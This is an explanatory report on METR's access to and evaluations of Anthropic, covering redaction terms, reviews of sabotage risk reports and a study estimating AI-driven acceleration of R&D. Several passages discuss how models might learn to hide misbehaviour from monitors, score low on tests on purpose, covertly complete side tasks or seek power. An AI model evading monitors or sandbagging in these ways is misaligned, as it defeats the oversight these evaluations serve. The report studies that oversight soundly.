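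METR also held back in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some claims that were unflattering to the companies. It also offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably allowed a company to drop out without METR announcing it. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in something so new, but they mean that a lack of complaints in the report doesn't prove METR had none. The October terms give METR a clearer right to complain, and it would help if METR said how readily it intends to use that right.

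The commitment to publish quickly is harder for METR to keep by itself. Anthropic has to read a draft before it can ask for redactions, and no account of the October terms mentions a deadline for that review. Even without a veto, a company could delay an unwelcome report for months by arguing over it. Nobody has accused Anthropic of this, but delay matters because AI companies replace their best models every few months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but this did not become public until 5 November, sixteen weeks later, partly because Anthropic took time to issue its own report.

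*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. The October terms allow METR to publish that often but do not seem to require it, and no account of them describes an escalation procedure. If METR found something urgent and Anthropic redacted the key evidence, METR could tell the public that it objected, but it is unclear whether it could show the evidence to a regulator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about AI development. A right to publish gives findings some weight by creating outside pressure, but that pressure is probably too slow for an emergency.

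METR declines to offer assurance. In accounting, an auditor who gives assurance takes some responsibility for telling outsiders that they can rely on a company's statements. METR only reports what it found with the access it had, so Anthropic could not fairly present an assessment with no alarming findings as a certificate of safety. METR's caution seems right given how immature the methods are, although a busy legislator may miss the difference between reporting findings and giving assurance.

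In November 2026 Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a co-author of the October review, said that METR needs a company's approval to interview its staff and insists on holding the interviews in private. Privacy matters because few people will criticise a safety decision in front of the manager who made it. The need for approval still limits METR, because the company can learn whom METR wants to interview and could refuse, though METR could then say so publicly.

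Redaction review may also expose people who spoke to METR in private interviews. Anthropic presumably reads METR's drafts before publication, and a draft that relies on one engineer's account may identify that engineer to colleagues who know who worked on what. METR can reduce this risk by combining several people's accounts or by finding a document that supports the same point. Both methods lose some detail, and the second works only if such a document exists.

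### One finding under three sets of rules

A made-up example shows how much depends on these rules. Suppose Anthropic writes in its Risk Report that one of its monitors has raised very few alerts about a new model, and cites this as evidence that the model behaves well. The six researchers find in the training records that in 30% of the model's practice tasks, Anthropic lowered the model's score whenever the same monitor raised an alert. Such training could teach a model to behave well, but also to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't catch, so METR concludes that the low number of alerts is weak evidence. That conclusion depends on the 30% figure, because the same practice in one task out of 10,000 would hardly matter.

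Anthropic says the figure is confidential. In its announcement, Anthropic called training information commercially sensitive, but the reported examples of redaction categories do not mention training. METR could therefore argue that the figure falls outside those categories, and Anthropic could reply that it is confidential intellectual property. Under the October terms, Anthropic makes the final decision. The table gives invented examples of what the public might read under those terms and under two other rules.

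| Rule | What the public would read in this hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| Veto | Nothing, if Anthropic used it. If METR dropped the finding to save the rest of the report, a report without it |
| Redaction with comment | "The low number of alerts is weak evidence of good behaviour. This conclusion depends significantly on a training figure that Anthropic redacted. METR does not consider the redaction justified." |
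| Full disclosure | "The low number of alerts is weak evidence of good behaviour. In 30% of training tasks, the model lost points whenever this monitor raised an alert, so it may have learned to avoid alerts by hiding misbehaviour." |

Evaluators who know that a company can block their report have a reason to soften it in advance, even if the company never uses its veto, and outsiders don't see the reports that are blocked. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues is a counterexample of sorts. Anthropic could block it or redact any part, but redacted nothing, and the authors said that their exchanges with the company had not changed their conclusions. The review was also fairly critical. That speaks well of Anthropic's conduct on that occasion, but outsiders know about it only because the review was published.

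Redaction with comment is much better than silence. In the hypothetical case, readers would learn which of Anthropic's arguments METR rejects, and that the dispute concerns training. A journalist or a legislator could ask the company about it. But readers could not judge whether METR was right, because the number that could settle the argument would be redacted. If Anthropic replied that METR had read too much into a minor feature of the training, readers would have to decide whom to trust.

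The published text could also be vaguer than the version in the table. Anthropic might argue that using the monitor in training at all was confidential, and METR could then say only that its conclusion depended on redacted information. Or the two sides might compromise, with METR writing "a substantial share of training tasks" instead of 30%. That phrase would preserve most of the argument and reveal very little to a competitor, so it would make sense for evaluators to propose such wording before accepting a redaction.

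With full disclosure, researchers elsewhere could test the conclusion by training a small model with the same penalty in 30% of its tasks and seeing whether it learned to evade the monitor. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment", and readers of a redacted finding have to rely on that, even when the judgement is METR's and not the company's. Releasing this figure would probably do Anthropic little harm, since it reveals a possible mistake more than a useful technique. The case for redaction would be much stronger if the figure showed competitors how to train a better model for less money.

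METR could also limit how much a redaction hides by testing safety claims that Anthropic has already published, but only if those claims are precise enough to be falsified. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. If Anthropic had already published the claim that few alerts meant good behaviour, readers could learn from even a heavily redacted report that this claim had failed.

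## How did this differ from what outside reviewers had been allowed to see?

Outsiders had read confidential Anthropic material several times before October 2026. In most cases Anthropic had already written an argument about how much risk its models posed, and the outsiders' job was to find the weak points in it. They could ask for more evidence and often got it, but Anthropic's staff decided what to send. The six METR researchers can look for evidence themselves.

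How much this difference matters depends on how well the earlier reviews worked. They worked better than one might expect, but their clearest failures came when Anthropic gave answers that the outside reviewers could not check.

### Employee-level access, but only to models

One outsider had employee-level access to Anthropic's models two years earlier. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, became a contractor at Anthropic to experiment on Claude 3 Opus in ways the public could not. He was building a "model organism" of scheming, a model that hides its real aims from its developers, so that researchers could study the behavior under controlled conditions. He had done almost all of the project at Redwood. The access let him simplify some experiments and add others, with help from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which later wrote internal reviews of the company's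 risk reports.

This was less like the 2026 arrangement than it sounds. Greenblatt was studying how a model behaves, not whether Anthropic's safeguards worked or its decisions were sound. Anthropic paid him, although he asked for as little as possible and received no shares. His contract let him criticise the company, but he needed written permission each time he disclosed confidential information, so Anthropic could have stopped him publishing any finding that depended on it.

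Greenblatt thought the arrangement could suit outside researchers who work on companies' safety policies, since they might naturally become third-party evaluators. METR's team is close to what he had in mind, except that Anthropic doesn't pay it and its access covers much more than AI models.

### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for ones that its safety policy might later require, and released it with an internal review and an outside review by METR.

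A small METR team received an unredacted draft on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also shared the draft internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to judge that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy. METR's team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

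METR still had to assume a lot about how Anthropic had built and tested the models. It listed its assumptions in a checklist and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability the tests were meant to measure, and whether the model had ever seemed to do badly on a test deliberately. METR could not publish the answers, and it mostly had to trust that Anthropic had given them in good faith.

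METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by asking the company to let its employees see the completed checklist, presumably so that they could point out errors. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees in private. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person this way. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is mildly reassuring, but one volunteer is a very small sample.

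One of Anthropic's answers on the checklist was probably wrong. METR had asked about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there may teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

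Anthropic then revised parts of its report. One of METR's three significant objections to the final version was its doubt that Opus 4 would reveal a misaligned aim in its written reasoning, and it cited the pressure as one reason. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone, since its own staff found the evidence and passed it on. But the mistake came to light only because METR asked a second question about that item. Someone with access to the training records might have caught it without relying on Anthropic to look again.

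METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and the estimate helped to show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap in ability. Anthropic showed METR the figures and explained some of its method, but METR could not directly verify them. Anthropic redacted the figures from the public report, with METR's approval.

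### Five redactions and a lot of correspondence

The next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks instead of ten. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR thought that publishing any of them in full would have had downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with fairly little downside.

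METR also made minor corrections to Anthropic's stated reasons for the cuts, which it could do only because it had read the missing text. Anthropic had attributed four of the cuts to protecting intellectual property, though one of those passages was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. It had attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason.

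The correspondence mattered more than the five passages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of what it told METR never appeared in the report. METR had a significant concern that Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for success, might teach the model to seek power. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for this. After seeing more of the scan's results and of the human checks on them, METR downgraded the concern to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had given those a basic review, and they seemed no more worrying than the rest.

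Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work. In another answer, it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score implied. Readers of the public report didn't have this information, which made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the report's other experiments.

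Some of METR's criticisms didn't require confidential information. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the system card, a technical document Anthropic publishes with a model, three of the 16 had at first called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but was very unsure how much. The natural next step would be to ask the five why they changed their answers.

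Anthropic could veto the March review, which METR said was because the two sides were still piloting the process. METR hoped that in future the company would only be able to make redactions. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared.

Anthropic's review before publication led METR to make one change, rewording a minor objection so that it revealed less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. The objection was awkward for Anthropic, which had argued that the two models were similar enough for the good behaviour of one to be evidence about the other. Private information had helped persuade METR that they might not be similar enough. But the objection stayed in METR's review, and METR said the missing detail was not essential to any of its main conclusions, so the change looks like ordinary protection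 of secrets.

Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. This is a good result, but readers may see a sound argument and not know that the company needed help to produce it. METR (2026) therefore published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. In 2025 it had published only its review of the final version, with a footnote counting the objections in an earlier review.

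### The missing answer

A staff survey, apparently the same one, came up again in May 2026, when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covered automated research and development. Anthropic had counted one employee's missing response to a question as negative. The survey included only 16 people, so one response was about 6% of the total.

The miscount was easy to fix, but METR's broader complaint was that even a correct count would give little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate the work completely.

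METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports since the model's release that it had automated an important field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to reflect Anthropic's planned corrections, no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence but still found the argument inadequate.

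As a reviewer of the Risk Report, METR could show that the survey was weak and recommend a larger one with more detailed questions, but it couldn't collect better evidence inside the company. When it returned to the subject in November, METR had extensive internal data as well as the Risk Report.

### How the terms compare

In its Frontier Risk Report, the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had already gone somewhat beyond reviewing companies' arguments by making its own assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. It had access to internal models and their raw reasoning, meaning the text the models wrote rather than a summary. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no other redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions.

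Anthropic had already let outsiders work directly on its own systems early in 2026, when METR spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and security.

The table compares these terms with those of the review of 20 October and the access that METR's six researchers now have.

| Engagement | Dates | Material and contact with staff | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
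| Greenblatt's research | 2024 | Employee-level access to models, and work with the Alignment Stress-Testing team | Written permission needed to disclose anything confidential |
| Review of the pilot sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review and sample test data. Slack channel, written answers and interviews | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic changed nothing |
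| Review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report and draft internal review. Slack channel, comments on the draft, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction. METR reworded one objection |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Internal models at four companies, with raw reasoning | Redaction, with a summary of its importance in the report |
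| Review of the automated research section | Published in May 2026 | Additional non-public material, and some from an earlier review | Probably a veto, as in March and October |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Published on 20 October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction. Anthropic used neither |
| Employee-level access | From October 2026 | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's risk teams, office space, and staff encouraged to share information | No veto. Redaction in set categories |

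Reviewers' access did not increase steadily. In 2025 METR's reviewers had a checklist, a Slack channel and interviews, while those whose work came out on 20 October 2026 had a single document. Anthropic's formal power over publication was also more explicit in 2026. The 2025 agreement came with an informal understanding that Anthropic would check METR's text only for leaks, not to approve its conclusions about risk.

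### The review of 20 October 2026

Anthropic published its August Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it had no plans to ship. The misalignment section deals mainly with Model 2 and Mythos 5. Outsiders could not test Model 2 without Anthropic's cooperation, so they depended heavily on what the company wrote about it.

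Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or severe undetected misalignment. It also thought its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment and from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capability. That is much less reassuring than good alignment or strong safeguards. A more capable successor to a well-aligned model might also be safe if trained in the same way, but limited capability offers less protection as models get better at sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it listed, as one limitation of its analysis, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

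The two organisations agreed on the rating for models that existed in mid-July, but the reviewers' reasons were much less reassuring about later models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), covers the review under a heading that says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Coverage that reported only the low risk would have left out the criticism of the methodology, which was more useful.

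METR had reached similar verdicts before. In 2025 it doubted Anthropic's alignment tests but was less troubled because Opus 4 was not very capable. In March 2026 METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Each time, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly for reasons that would not apply to a stronger model or an unreleased one, and Model 2 had no record of public use.

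### What the private examples changed

The unpublished examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think less of Anthropic's monitoring and to see two routes to sabotage as riskier, but did not change their overall verdict. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same rating as METR while placing too much trust in the safeguards behind it.

For many purposes the second point matters more. A company deciding whether to give its agents more freedom needs to know how well its monitoring works, and so does a legislator deciding whether to rely on monitoring in a law. Agents' limited capability can make up for weak monitoring for a while, but people who believe the monitoring is strong will be slow to improve it before the agents become too capable for it.

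Supplying the examples counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted only to impress its reviewers would have chosen others. But a few striking failures may have made the monitoring look worse than its full record would.

Private evidence can help a company's case as well as hurt it. In March it settled several of METR's objections to the report on Opus 4.6, including one about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. It strengthened others, such as one about the differences between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. In each case, the public text left out details that a careful reader would need to judge how strong an argument was, and the reader could not have guessed whether those details would strengthen or weaken it.

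Anthropic's right to read drafts probably improved the October review slightly. METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback, mostly to wording and clarity, though some improved its methodology. An evaluator can get the same benefit by showing a company its drafts without letting it veto publication.

Relying on one document limited the reviewers more seriously. In 2025 a follow-up question had exposed the mistake about the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. The reviewers could have caught a similar honest mistake in the internal Risk Report only if it contradicted something else in the report or something they already knew.

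## What did METR learn inside Anthropic?

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR was quite uncertain about the size of the increase and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The team was not unanimous. The study, published on 5 November, is the main evidence so far of what an outside evaluator can learn with a lot of access to a frontier developer.

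### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied the company's own figures for benchmark results, computing power used to train models, headcount and how much its employees used AI. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

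*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which is a little longer. It includes measurements from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

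Anthropic announced its arrangement with the six researchers nine weeks into the study, which had two weeks left. Some of the six probably worked on it, since METR would have had little reason to familiarize a second team with the same records, but this is a guess because the six are unnamed.

The study's terms were also narrower than the ones Anthropic announced. Anthropic could decline individual data requests and redact anything non-public. METR worked mainly from data the company supplied, whereas the six should be able to search many internal systems themselves. So the study is good evidence about generous access but only indirect evidence about employee-level access, which might have revealed more.

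METR almost certainly saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and did not test the models itself, though accounts of its access differ. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR did not have "unrestricted access" to them, which leaves open that it had some. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR neither requested nor received access to try them. METR's list supports Brinsa, because it includes benchmark scores for internal models but not use of the models. Anthropic did give METR free tokens to use its AI, but METR used them mostly to analyse data.

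METR's central estimate relies on tests that Anthropic ran. METR could not rerun any of them on an unreleased model to check the scores. Doing so might not have helped much, because METR's own hardest tasks had already failed in June to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR also needed comparable results going back several years to measure a trend, and Anthropic had them.

### How AECI turns test results into a rate

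The results were scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the original index to combine many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but a year or two later they may get nearly everything right, and the benchmark can then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

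The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. It assigns each model a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise as models become capable enough for it. The formula for a model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If a(C − D) is 2, the model should score 88%, rising to 98% at 4 and about 99.8% at 6. Statistical software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit real models' scores. Analysts can then place a new model on the scale using whichever benchmarks it has been tested on.

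Those percentages also show why tests distinguish less well between models as scores approach the maximum. Going from 2 to 4 is the same gain in capability as going from 4 to 6, but the first raises the score by ten points and the second by less than two. Near the top, a few faulty questions can hide a large difference in ability. METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among its reasons for caution.

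Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and added its own tests. When it used the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The internal and public results overlapped only slightly, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with one that Epoch publishes. Nobody outside the company could calculate AECI from public data.

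To find out how quickly the scores were rising, METR divided the rate of increase since October 2025 by the earlier rate. This ratio is unaffected by the size of a point on the scale, but it still depends on a point meaning the same thing for strong models as for weaker ones.

### What 1.9 times means

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so a year at the new rate brings as much progress as about 23 months at the old one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

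The table converts METR's other figures in the same way.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | About 24, with 16 or 36 unsurprising |

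The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains, and treats the choice of models as fixed. METR got the wider range by varying its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data could also fit an acceleration of 1.1 times, which is hardly any and is below the interval's lower bound of 1.5.

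The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret, and METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including their scores distorts the picture of Anthropic's progress. If the first explanation is right, a number closer to 1.4 is more plausible, and if the second is right, 1.9 is easier to defend.

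METR's choice of baseline also affects how large the acceleration looks. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so most of it falls in a period when the industry was already progressing quickly. But Anthropic's own progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could exaggerate its later acceleration.

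All these numbers are for "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. For example, a model could get much better at fixing a defined bug without getting better at deciding which research project is worth a month of computing power.

METR based its overall judgement on both AECI and internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR wrote that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. "About twice" is probably best read as the considered opinion of people who saw a great deal, partly supported by the AECI estimate.

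### Models with no release date

Inside access made a modest difference to the benchmark estimate of acceleration. Mowshowitz says that the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, had already given outsiders an estimate of about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

It mattered more for interpreting the estimate. Mowshowitz writes that with the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate, in which case Anthropic might soon return to that rate. If Anthropic's rate of improvement had really changed, it would keep making two years' progress every year. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, but didn't prove it.

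METR knew the day on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include unreleased models in a trend. These dates also help with released models, because a company that becomes more careful about releases can seem to be slowing down when it isn't. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart but spends three extra months testing the second before releasing it. The release dates would be nine months apart, and an outsider who relied on them would calculate a rate of improvement one third too low.

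METR also saw Anthropic's internal compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. More training compute usually makes a better model, so the explanation was plausible. Outsiders had no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models, and could reasonably have guessed that Mythos Preview was unusually large.

Compute still contributes to Anthropic's progress, as it did before October 2025, but METR found that it did not explain the change in pace. This is probably the study's firmest finding. METR had data on compute in each area of training and could interview researchers who knew what the numbers meant. A year earlier, it had been shown Anthropic's estimate of effective compute for Opus 4 but could not verify it directly.

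### How much of the increase was due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. AI's share of Anthropic's total research progress would be smaller. If the company is progressing at twice its old rate, half of its present progress comes from the acceleration, and AI would account for about 80% of that half, or 40% of the total.

If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would progress at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making it about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also derives a speedup of about 1.7 from METR's figures. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times instead of 2, the speedup from AI would be about 1.2 or 2.1.

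METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. It thought that other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share had since grown. Much of its reasoning is redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

The interviews gave METR some idea of what explained the figures. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding before, and that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help. These are only two people's accounts, and each may be right about their own part of the company. METR could compare them with data on headcount and AI use, which it would not have had if it had interviewed the same people from outside.

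The second account describes people doing research with AI's help, which METR understood was still the usual pattern. AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers told METR about "signs of life", early indications that it might soon.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and found none that seemed likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, a faster company could build AI that is better at research, which would make the company faster still. But the finding is fairly weak evidence that this will happen, because a new bottleneck may become visible only after AI has removed the old ones. For example, if AI wrote all the code instantly, researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

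### The twelvefold speedup

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger estimate of their own speedup. In informal Slack polls, where they voted by adding emoji to a message, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model was making them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR had good reasons to be cautious about the vote. Staff who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to vote, and people who can see their colleagues' votes may be influenced by them. The question is also hard to answer accurately, because people don't know how long the same work would have taken them without AI, or whether they would have done it at all. In its May review, METR (2026) had already discounted a more formal survey of Anthropic staff, partly because of how the survey framed its questions.

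A twelvefold multiple also implies more than most people probably intend. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier, much weaker claim of a fourfold gain. One natural interpretation of that claim is that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if all its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The piece says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

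Counting output avoids some of these problems but has others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. When he assumed that each line of code was as good as before and no wordier, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is a large one when AI writes most of the code.

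There is a case for taking something close to the twelvefold figure seriously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would need to be for AI to double Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra did not work on METR's study or see its unredacted version. The argument goes like this:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
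2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from the compute used for experiments. If both matter equally, in a standard economic model the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same compute, researchers' labour would have to increase four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers would need a still larger speedup to keep the same pace, perhaps about ten times.

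Ten is close to the staff's twelve, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because the second step squares the number from the first, which magnifies any error in it. If Anthropic's overall acceleration were 1.4 times, as in METR's calculation with all developers, similar assumptions would give a labour speedup of only about three times before allowing for harder ideas. Different assumptions about the importance of experiments would also change the answer.

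The argument does explain why an employee can feel many times faster while the company improves its models only twice as fast. Brinsa describes an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up but still has to wait for a training run. Ten quick experiments may also produce nothing worth keeping. The poll is compatible with METR's estimate but provides very little evidence for it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

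Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's other important discovery was that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in its models (Benzinga, 2026).

In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. That is 1.5% short of 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

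Anthropic's public sentence, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with its central estimate. METR's October figures, taken at face value, also imply that AI had sped the company up by about 1.7 times. But the sentence would be equally true if the speedup were 1.2 times, and some informed outsiders believed it was about that small. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone with that expectation could have read Anthropic's sentence and seen no reason to change it.

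The exact number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable, has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary of the July version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research.

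This appears to be the early-warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed. In the same review of the Risk Report's section on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Both can be true because a company should reach an early-warning threshold before the danger becomes serious. But if METR is right about the threshold, Anthropic gave its warning late.

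In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's study as showing that it already had. That reading is reasonable but not certain, because the policy and the study use different baselines. The policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained rate, whereas METR used the average over a 19-month period that included a slow stretch. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace well above that average, twice the average could still fall short of the threshold.

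Anthropic has not disputed the general direction of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. His agreement makes it less likely that METR misunderstood the data, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because METR and Anthropic relied on much of the same information.

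The study also changed some outsiders' expectations. Lifland and colleagues had been forecasting when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz made a smaller adjustment, noting that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card six weeks earlier.

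### The check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

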